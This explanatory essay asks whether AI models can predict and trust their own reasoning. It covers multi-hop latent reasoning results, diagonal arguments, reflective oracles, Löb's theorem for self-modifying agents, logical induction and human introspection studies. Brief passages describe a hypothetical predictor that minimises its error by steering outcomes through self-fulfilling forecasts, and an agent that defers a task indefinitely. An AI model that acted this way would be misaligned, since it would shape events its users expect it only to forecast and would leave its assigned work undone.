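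Reuse gives the model "Okafor", but not the rule the two heads used to find the name. Similarly, people can imagine hearing a joke and notice that they would laugh without learning much about what makes it funny. Reuse also can't show what the network would do if one of its weights were different, because the network can only run the weights it has. To discover a general tendency, such as giving in when users object, the network would have to simulate many cases and compare them.

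The imagined run can also differ from the real one. The words of the question surround the quoted sentence and may affect how the network processes it. The difference is bigger when the model would normally write a long chain of thought before answering, because a single forward pass can't reproduce the hundreds of passes used to write it. The model can still write out the reasoning and reach an answer, but then it has done the task rather than predicted the result.

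### How many steps fit into a forward pass

The vowel question takes two steps, completing the sentence and then examining the answer. Researchers measure how many such steps a model can take without writing out its reasoning by asking it multi-hop questions, in which each answer leads to the next question. These questions are mostly about the outside world, but a network modeling its own inference without writing anything down would face the same limits.

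Even combining two facts can be difficult for a model. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, with questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text, since a model could have memorised the connection. The best models combined the facts in about 80 per cent of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5 per cent when it was a year.

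How a model learned the facts also affects whether it can combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), models fine-tuned on invented facts failed to combine two of them but could combine one with a natural fact. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on chains of two to four hops. The layers required grew linearly with the number of hops, and the training data required grew exponentially. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), two-hop reasoning about birth years barely emerged in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. They answered about half the questions correctly, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text preceded the question.

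The largest models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions, while the much older GPT-4 managed 9.7 and 3.9 per cent. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Gemini's scores fell to 46 and 18 per cent without filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. The filler carries no information about the answer, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly and estimated a little under a 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated its scores.

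Questions like these require both recalling facts and carrying out steps in sequence. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the need for recall in *The Depth Ceiling*. They gave models a list of connections that formed a star, with several equally long branches from a centre, and named the point at the end of one branch. The model had to output the first point on that branch, which requires tracing the whole branch. Training rewarded only the final answer, and each model trained on branches of a single length.

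A small transformer learned to trace three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned five. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune, reached seven with examples in its prompt. These figures are lenient because they count any performance reliably above chance. Models trained successfully on five-step problems could also handle up to eight steps, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps failed. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help. In earlier work, small transformers trained on short and long problems together had handled at least 15 steps. These networks seem able to run longer silent procedures than they learn from training on final answers alone. When trained to write the steps down, the models solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates.

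More hidden steps don't necessarily produce step-by-step reasoning. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined a model that passes vectors back to itself instead of writing out a chain of thought. On arithmetic problems with two or three steps, the intermediate results were visible in these vectors, but on problems with four or more steps, no complete chain was visible.

The highest count on factual questions comes from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that reportedly uses looping. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 improvised questions, with at least 20 attempts at each. One question asked for a chemical element. Its atomic number was the letter count of an inventor's surname, and Belgrade's airport bears that inventor's name. Other versions identified Belgrade only indirectly, as the last capital city along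 the Danube, and then identified the Danube indirectly too. Each row of the table adds a link to the chain:

| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace, which is Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates the limit at four to five hops for Astra and two to three for Sol, at least when some of the facts are fairly obscure. The test was informal, but the difference is large.

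It is less clear that looping caused it. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI researchers responded to the first reports by saying that they had limited looping. Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* (2026) that repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, so a bigger model would have the same effect. Subramani suspects that looping has a particular advantage, because activations return to the early layers, where the network can retrieve facts that it needed only after passing those layers the first time. That fits the experiments that fed later activations back into earlier layers. Looping would also help reuse, since the network could produce an imagined answer in one round and examine it in the next.

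In four or five hops, a model can imagine an easy answer and draw a conclusion or two from it, or apply a coarse rule about its own behaviour. Simulating a 32-layer network layer by layer would take at least 32 sequential steps, each requiring far more calculation than looking up a fact. Unless a network has learned a much longer silent procedure than these tests have found, it will have to run any self-model that needs so many steps in its chain of thought, where people can read it.

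## Can a system predict itself and trust itself without contradiction?

A system with room for a self-model and enough steps to run it can still fail to predict itself, because its response to the prediction may make the prediction false. Suppose a language model is asked whether its next word will be "no", and can only answer "yes" or "no". If it writes "no", its next word is "no", so it should have answered "yes". If it writes "yes", its next word isn't "no", so that answer is wrong too. Both answers are wrong even if the model contains perfect information about which word it will write.

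### Doing the opposite of the prediction

A program that predicts from other programs' code whether they will output 0 or 1 must fail on at least one of them. Given any such predictor, Kleene's recursion theorem allows a programmer to write a program that obtains its own code, runs the predictor on it and outputs the opposite of the prediction. The predictor's answer about this program is therefore wrong, unless the predictor never finishes and so gives no answer.

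Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's method of changing every entry on the diagonal of an infinite table to get a sequence that differs from every row. Turing used such an argument in 1936 to prove that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the computation will stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop and then does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

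In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have. Suppose a program D could decide whether any given program ever outputs the number 7. Let A be a program that outputs 7 and B a program that never does. Another program could run D on itself, then behave exactly like B if D's answer was yes and exactly like A if it was no. Either answer would be wrong.

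A forward pass always finishes, and there are only finitely many inputs of a given length, so one could in principle answer any question about a network's behaviour on those inputs by trying them all. Turing's and Rice's theorems matter more for a model that can write text or run programs without limit. But as the question about the next word shows, even a system with limited memory and time can do something other than what was predicted, as long as it receives the prediction before it acts. An observer who hides the prediction can be right every time, even about a program that would do the opposite of any prediction it received.

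In a related argument from 1950, the philosopher Karl Popper claimed that a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future states, even in a world that follows the laws of classical physics. It would need complete and current information about itself, but recording this information changes the machine, so the record is always out of date. In 1960, the neuroscientist Donald MacKay made an argument about human choices. Suppose a scientist calculates from the state of a woman's brain that she will choose tea. If she came to believe the prediction, her brain would no longer be in the state that the scientist used. The scientist might allow for this change and find a prediction that would come true if she believed it. But MacKay pointed out that its truth would then depend on her believing it, so she would not be mistaken if she rejected it.

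In 2008, the physicist David Wolpert proved limits on prediction that do not depend on how the predictor works. He defined an inference device as anything that can be set up to address a yes-or-no question and then gives an answer. Even an infinitely fast device can't correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" Wolpert also proved that two devices can't each be able to predict the other if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. If device A is set up to predict whether B will answer yes, and B is set up to predict whether A will answer no, they can't both be right, because A is right only if their answers match and B is right only if they differ.

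### Predictions that remain true

These arguments are about predictions of a definite outcome. A predictor that gives probabilities has more options. Let $p$ be the predicted chance that a system will act, and let $g(p)$ be the actual chance once the system has taken the prediction into account. The prediction is consistent if it is a fixed point of $g$:

$$p=g(p)$$

Suppose a system becomes less likely to act as the predicted probability of its acting, $p$, rises, so that the actual probability is $g(p)=1-p$. A prediction of 70 per cent would produce an actual chance of 30 per cent. Even this system has one correct prediction, 50 per cent, because the only solution of $p=1-p$ is one half.

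A fixed point always exists if $g$ is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. The graph is on or above the diagonal line $g(p)=p$ at $p=0$ and on or below it at $p=1$, so it must meet the line somewhere. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to any finite number of probabilities at once, even if they all affect one another. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, as well as Herbert Simon, used the theorem to answer the objection that a published prediction can't be correct if publishing it influences the behaviour it predicts. Simon's example was an election poll that changes how people vote.

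The guarantee fails if the system follows a threshold rule. Suppose it acts exactly when the predicted chance that it will act is below one half. Any prediction below one half makes the action certain, and any other prediction rules it out, so no prediction is correct. The graph of $g$ jumps over the diagonal without meeting it. A language model that always outputs its most probable word can behave like this, because a tiny change in the probabilities can switch the word.

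There can also be more than one solution. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies (2009)*, a chapter in a handbook of sociology, recounts that Robert Merton coined its title phrase in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run. In a minimal version, the bank has two customers and fails only if both withdraw their money. Each withdraws independently with probability $p$, the published chance of failure. The actual chance of failure is then $g(p)=p^2$, which has the fixed points 0 and 1. A forecaster will be right whether they announce that the bank is certain to fail or certain to survive, so their choice between the two forecasts in effect decides what happens to the bank.

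The Predict-O-Matic, which John_Maxwell imagined as a dualist, comes from Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). In the story, an intern at the company that builds the machine worries that it will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies, while others reply that it merely minimises its prediction errors. But minimising errors can itself favour self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose the chance that a concert sells out is $0.1+0.8p$ when the published forecast is $p$. The only consistent forecast, meaning one that equals the chance it produces, is 50 per cent. If the penalty for a forecast is the square of its error, the penalty for this forecast is always 0.25. With a forecast of 100 per cent, the concert sells out nine times in ten, so the average penalty is only 0.1. A forecast of 0 per cent has the same average penalty. In general, the average penalty is $0.1+0.6p(1-p)$,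 which is highest at the consistent forecast.

A predictor can arrive at a self-fulfilling prophecy without recognising itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a reply to Demski, points out that the machine only has to know of something whose predictions always seem to come true. It might then keep revising its forecast until the forecast seemed plausible. In the bank example, suppose a predictor repeatedly replaces its forecast with the chance of failure that the forecast would produce. Starting from 90 per cent, it gets 81, 66, 43, 19 and 3 per cent, and continues towards zero, so the revision procedure determines which prophecy it reaches, although nobody planned this. Only a starting forecast of exactly 100 per cent would not lead to zero.

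The same thing can happen with an unannounced prediction that a system makes about itself. A system that predicts it will fail at a hard problem may give up early and so make the prediction true, even though it would have solved the problem if it had predicted a better chance of success.

### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions that a program might be unable to answer by itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined one that can answer questions about machines that consult the same oracle. A question consists of a machine $M$ and a probability $p$, and asks whether $M$ is more likely than $p$ to output 1. The oracle $O$ is reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every machine that is certain to stop with an output of 0 or 1:

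$$P(M=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1$$

$$P(M=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0$$

If the two probabilities are equal, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

This exception handles the threshold rule. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below one half, the machine would be more likely than not to output 1, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. If $q$ were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time. Both cases are contradictory, so $q$ must be exactly one half, where the oracle is allowed to randomise. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the oracle answers 1 a fifth of the time and the machine outputs 1 four fifths of the time.

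On the graph, randomising fills the jump with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's to functions like this, which can take a range of values at one point. Fallenstein and colleagues used an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that a single oracle can be reflective for all machines.

An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 pays \$20 and action 1 pays \$15, which the agent values at 1 and 0.75. Fallenstein and colleagues build a machine that outputs 1 with probability

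$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}=\frac{0.75-1+1}{2}=0.375$$

where $u(a)$ is the value of action $a$. The agent asks whether this probability is more than one half and uses the answer as its action. The answer is 0, so it takes the \$20. The method also works if the payoffs depend on other agents who reason in the same way, whereas agents who tried to simulate one another would never finish.

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so perfect mutual prediction is impossible for the same reason as with Wolpert's two devices. Players with a reflective oracle each choose heads half the time. In general, such players play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle, so a game with several equilibria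 has several possible oracles. As with the bank, consistency doesn't determine which one the players get.

The contrary machine can use the oracle to get a correct probability for its own output, but it can't reliably learn from the oracle which output it will produce. The oracle isn't an ordinary program, though according to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a program can approximate some reflective oracles by making guesses that eventually converge. The program may be unable to tell when its guesses are good enough. The same paper describes the assumption that all players share one oracle as hard to justify.

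### Why a theory cannot vouch for its own proofs

A system may also have to rely on reasoning that it hasn't done yet. If it rewrites its own code, or leaves a decision to a later version of itself, it needs some reason to think the later version will reason correctly. It can't work out every future conclusion in advance, so a general guarantee would help.

Logicians studied this question for formal theories, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. One example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers. Because numbers can encode sentences and proofs, a theory about numbers can express claims about its own proofs. For such a theory $T$, write $\Box\varphi$ for the claim that $T$ proves the sentence $\varphi$. In 1931, Kurt Gödel used a diagonal construction to find a sentence that amounts to "$T$ does not prove this sentence". If $T$ is consistent, meaning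 that it proves no contradiction, the sentence is true and $T$ can't prove it. Gödel also showed that if $T$ is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

A theory that could guarantee its own proofs would prove $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ for every sentence $\varphi$: if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this is possible only for sentences that $T$ can already prove:

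$$\text{If } T\vdash\Box\varphi\to\varphi,\ \text{then } T\vdash\varphi$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". A construction much like Kleene's produces this sentence.

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\psi$. Then $T$ also proves that it proves $\psi$, because checking a proof is mechanical.
2. Since $\psi$ amounts to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$", $T$ can combine these two results to prove $\varphi$. All of this reasoning can take place inside $T$, so $T\vdash\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi$.
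3. By assumption, $T\vdash\Box\varphi\to\varphi$. It follows that $T\vdash\Box\psi\to\varphi$.
4. But $\Box\psi\to\varphi$ is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$, and therefore also $\Box\psi$.
5. Combining this with step 3, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

For the false sentence $0=1$, the claim $\Box(0=1)\to 0=1$ means that $T$ is consistent. If $T$ proved this claim, it would also prove $0=1$, which gives Gödel's result on consistency as a special case.

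### An agent that acts only on proofs

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that this is a problem for AI systems that modify themselves. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, describes agents that approve building very similar agents, like a tile repeating across a floor. It calls the problem these agents face the Löbian obstacle.

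*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyzes a simple agent design. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. It takes a suggestion only if the suggestion comes with a proof, in a theory $T$, that the expected result is at least as good as that of the default. Its human designers can easily justify this design because they believe what $T$ proves, and so believe that the expected result of whatever the agent does is at least as good as that of the default.

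Now suppose the agent considers building a successor with the same design and theory. It doesn't know what the successor will observe or do, so it has to use the designers' general argument. To do that, it must prove that any action $T$ proves to be at least as good as the default really is at least as good. By Löb's theorem, $T$ could prove this for every action only if it already proved that every action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst possible policy. If $T$ is a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, the agent can't approve the successor, even if the successor has exactly the same code.

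Adding an axiom that the successor's proofs are trustworthy makes $T$ inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show what can go wrong. An agent's only goal is for somebody to press a button at some time. Each day, it can press the button or leave the decision to an identical agent the next day. It reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have proved that somebody will press it later, so there's no harm in waiting. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses ZFC presses the button straight away, because the obstacle to trusting its successor's proofs also stops it from completing this argument.

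One partial solution is for each successor to use a weaker theory. An agent with theory $T_7$, which includes the axiom that proofs in $T_6$ are trustworthy, can approve a successor that uses $T_6$. After seven rewrites, no weaker theories remain. A better solution is an infinite series in which each theory proves the next one trustworthy, but only for a restricted type of statement. An example is "for every time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world before $t$", if a program can check each case. An agent that uses this series can justify rewriting itself indefinitely.

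Löb's theorem still applies when computing power is limited. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for agents with limited memory and processing speed that write proofs about themselves and one another.

### Replacing truth with probability

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents another approach, by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit where much of this work took place. Alfred Tarski had proved that a sufficiently expressive language can't define its own truth, because it would then contain a liar sentence, which is true exactly when it is false. Christiano and colleagues replaced truth with a probability function $P$ and added a symbol for $P$ to the language, so that its sentences can refer to $P$ itself.

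Exact self-knowledge is still impossible. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains this with a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to "$P(G)$ is less than 1". Suppose $P$ assigned probability 1 to every true claim about its own values and to no false ones. If $P(G)$ were less than 1, the claim that it is less than 1 would have probability 1, and so would $G$, which is a contradiction. If $P(G)$ were 1, the claim that it is less than 1 would also have probability 1, even though it is false.

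Christiano and colleagues therefore required only one direction, and only for open intervals with rational endpoints $a$ and $b$:

$$a<P(\varphi)<b\;\Rightarrow\;P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1$$

The corner marks indicate that the sentence inside $P$ mentions $\varphi$ by name. A sentence equivalent to "my probability is less than 80 per cent" must have a probability of exactly 80 per cent, since any lower value would make it certain and any higher value would rule it out. $P$ then assigns 100 per cent probability to the claim that this value is between 79 and 81 per cent, or between any closer limits on either side of 80, but not to the claim that it is exactly 80. This tiny uncertainty prevents the contradiction. Such a function exists, again by Kakutani's theorem.

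*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presented this result as an approach to the Löb problem, but it has serious limitations. The proof shows that $P$ exists but provides no way to compute it. $P$ also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the reflection principle, because this leads to another contradiction.

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that $P$ assigns all its probability to non-standard models, interpretations of arithmetic that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, "somebody presses the button on some day" can be true because of a day that comes after every ordinary day. This helps explain how the procrastination paradox can return, as Fallenstein and Soares report it does for this system. Reflective oracles have the same weakness. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination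 paradox* shows that an oracle can consistently report that the agents will eventually press the button even though none ever does.

Using probabilities doesn't remove Tarski's limit altogether. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that if a probability function has to interpret arithmetic in terms of the ordinary numbers, the language of arithmetic can't define the function for all the relevant sentences.

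### A market for beliefs about oneself

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) described a program that can compute its probabilities. They compare it to a stock market in which every sentence has a share worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day $n$ is the program's probability for that sentence on that day. A slow process publishes theorems one after another. The program is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

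Garrabrant and colleagues' program calculates how a set of traders would respond to different prices, then finds prices at which their trades would gain almost nothing. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist because the traders' strategies are continuous by definition. This excludes another threshold rule, in which a trader buys below a certain price and abruptly switches to selling above it.

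Sentences about today's or tomorrow's prices also have prices, so the program has beliefs about its own beliefs. If it regularly mispriced sentences such as "the price of sentence X today is above 70 cents", traders could exploit the error. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns to price such sentences near $1 when they are true and near $0 when they are false, except in borderline cases.

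The program learns to assign probabilities very close to 80 per cent to sentences of the form "on day $n$, the probability of this sentence is below 80 per cent". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true, so traders would buy. If it were clearly above, the sentence would be false, and they would sell. The price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

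The program also learns to trust its later beliefs. If it is asked to assume that its later probability for a sentence will be above 95 per cent, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 95 per cent, even if it would otherwise assign a low one. Paradoxical sentences are an exception, because it can expect its later beliefs about them to be mistaken. The program also comes to expect that Peano arithmetic will produce no contradiction in proofs below practically any length one can specify, but it never becomes certain that no proof of any length contains one.

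These guarantees apply only after the program has learned the relevant pattern, and there are only poor bounds on how long that takes. They don't guarantee a correct belief about any single sentence on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the program as impractical because it uses resources inefficiently. It also isn't designed to make decisions.

### Graded beliefs and no axioms

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies the theorems of Gödel, Tarski and Löb to generative AI models and concludes that unrestricted self-verification is impossible. This is correct for the formal theories in its argument, but a trained network need not meet the conditions of Löb's proof. The proof requires a system that accepts everything that follows from what it accepts and that, whenever it proves something, can prove that it has done so. A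 language model can assert two premises and deny the conclusion. It can also write "everything I conclude is true" without thereby becoming committed to $0=1$, though writing this doesn't make it true.

Graded beliefs also help. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A system can believe that it is right 95 per cent of the time when it is 95 per cent confident, without having to accept any particular conclusion. People can check its record to see whether it is right that often. Probabilistic reflection does rule out exact knowledge of one's own probabilities, but a network that computes with rounded numbers does not need that much precision.

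The researchers who studied these problems did not expect AI systems to be theorem provers. A MIRI researcher wrote, in a comment published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, that practical advanced systems will almost certainly not be based on logic. The researcher used logic to study how a system should handle uncertainty when it can't work out all the consequences of what it knows. Fallenstein and Soares add that a self-improving system may well use formal proofs when it needs very high confidence about some property of its successor's code. The Löbian obstacle would then apply to those proofs, even if the rest of the system's reasoning was informal. The system could still prove some things, such as that a particular program never writes outside its own memory, because that doesn't require trusting all of the program's future proofs.

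Diagonal arguments apply to networks. No training will enable a model to answer the question about its next word correctly, and a model that reads a prediction of its behaviour can do something else. Predicting probabilities helps only if the model's behaviour changes smoothly with the prediction. When the prediction is written text, the model can respond very differently to "49 per cent" and "50 per cent", so Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee that an accurate prediction exists. This seldom matters in ordinary use, because a model's behaviour doesn't usually depend on a prediction in a way that makes the prediction false. For example, a model can predict without paradox that it would complete the sentence about Mrs Okafor with "Okafor".

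Procrastination and self-fulfilling predictions are more realistic problems, because neither depends on axioms. An AI agent could put off a task indefinitely if, in each session, it trusts itself to finish the task in the next one. But unlike the agent with the button, it could check its record and see that the task is unfinished.

Demski and colleagues describe an agent that has to press a red or a green button, then forgets its choice and has to choose again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing if its choices differ. If the agent thinks that its other choice is red with probability $r$, pressing red is worth $5r$ dollars on average and pressing green $10(1-r)$, so red is better whenever $r$ is more than two thirds. An agent that expects itself to press red will therefore do so both times, which makes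 its prediction correct but gets it \$5 instead of \$10.

Their theorems about self-trust have to assume that such cases don't occur. One shows that an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoffs depend only on its behaviour and it doesn't get stuck in a situation like the one with the buttons. Demski and colleagues call the second assumption bold and unjustifiable because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

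## How much do humans know about their own reasoning?

The limits of space, time and consistency apply to brains as well as to computers, yet people often think about their own thinking. A student notices that her answer can't be right, finds the line where she dropped a minus sign and decides to watch for such slips in future. This suggests an argument from analogy. A brain is a network of neurons, cells that send one another signals through connections of varying strength, and people use their brains both to reason and to reflect on that reasoning. So at least one kind of network can represent and reason about its own reasoning.

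If reflection comes from the activity of neurons, as nearly all neuroscientists assume, the argument shows that such a network is possible. It doesn't show that a transformer could be one, or that learning to predict text would make it one. The argument also depends on people knowing how they reason, and psychologists have found many cases in which they don't.

### How brains differ from transformers

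Brain activity is recurrent, meaning that signals travel in loops and can keep a thought going without new input. A transformer's forward pass runs in one direction. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note that such a network seems at first to lack the loop a system would need to model its own processes. But they mention two partial substitutes. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, and the text a model writes feeds into later passes.

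Brains also learn throughout life. A man who keeps forgetting names can remember these failures years later and start writing names down. A language model's weights are fixed, so it has no lasting memory of a conversation unless a program saves notes and adds them to later inputs.

People can also learn about themselves from their bodies, as when a racing heart alerts them to their own fear, but these signals are not very reliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Valins and Ray in which people with a fear of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before electric shocks but not when a snake appeared. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but knew they weren't heartbeats. When asked, though, they did not report being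 any less afraid.

None of these differences seems to rule out reflection on reasoning. Finding a dropped minus sign doesn't require a body, and a chain of thought provides a loop by feeding a network's output back to it as input. Lacking lasting memory is probably a bigger handicap, particularly for knowing one's own dispositions, which people learn partly by watching themselves for years.

### Explaining one's own choices

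Nisbett and Wilson's article is the best-known case against introspection. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly all of them denied it.

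In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Memorising "ocean" and "moon", for example, made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the frequency of the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

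Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, much as an outsider would. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had participants read a job applicant's file. Versions of the file differed in five details, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and estimated how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who had not read the file estimated how such details would affect their own ratings.

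For ratings of intelligence, the participants' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The observers' estimates had a correlation of 0.98. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, the participants' correlations were only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers were about equally inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Tests of privileged access in language models use the same principle.

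Each of these correlations compares only five averages, which can hide what individual participants knew. Critics who reanalysed the data found signs that participants had real access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

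*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the causes of a decision rather than whether they can introspect on the process of deciding. A shopper could be right that she compared the weave of the stockings without knowing why the last pair looked better. This objection does limit what the experiment proves, but the shopper would have to know about the effect of position to correct for it, so she lacks knowledge she would need to improve her reasoning.

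### Explaining choices that people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false explanations for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

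Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 switches straight away, and no more than 26 per cent even when Johansson and colleagues counted suspicions that came up later. They were no worse at noticing switches between similar faces than between dissimilar ones. Their explanations of switched choices were as detailed, confident and emotional as those of real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Other explanations still fitted the original choice, as when a participant shown a solemn face praised the woman's smile.

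This effect is called choice blindness. The switch may change people's preferences, so that they correctly report what they now prefer and are wrong only about having preferred it all along. Even then, they don't notice that their preferences have changed.

Split-brain patients provide more dramatic examples. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, which also controls the right hand. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* recounts an experiment in which a patient's left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, which matched the snow. When asked why, he answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean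 out a chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* describes a patient who stood up in response to a written command that only his right hemisphere received, and explained that he needed to stretch.

Researchers still disagree about how far the operation divides the mind. A review, *Split-Brain*, leaves open whether it divides consciousness, and *Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient whose two hemispheres seemed to work separately on automatic comparisons but together on deliberate ones. More recent patients in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* showed the classic separation after a complete cut, but a patient who kept only the rear part of the corpus callosum showed none. Whatever the answer, the confabulations require only that the part of the brain producing the explanation lacked the relevant information. The patients gave no sign of noticing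 that anything was missing.

### Evidence that people can introspect

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people know how they choose. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen quality. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and what method they had used, such as considering only the most important attribute. The experimenters estimated the actual weights and methods by fitting mathematical models to the choices.

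The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies on homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists who read a description of the studies on homes had predicted 0.44. Between 35 and 47 per cent of participants identified their method correctly, compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard by showing an observer all of a participant's choices and paying the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were still lower than the participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore had some information that an observer couldn't infer from their choices, though an observer could infer much of the rest.

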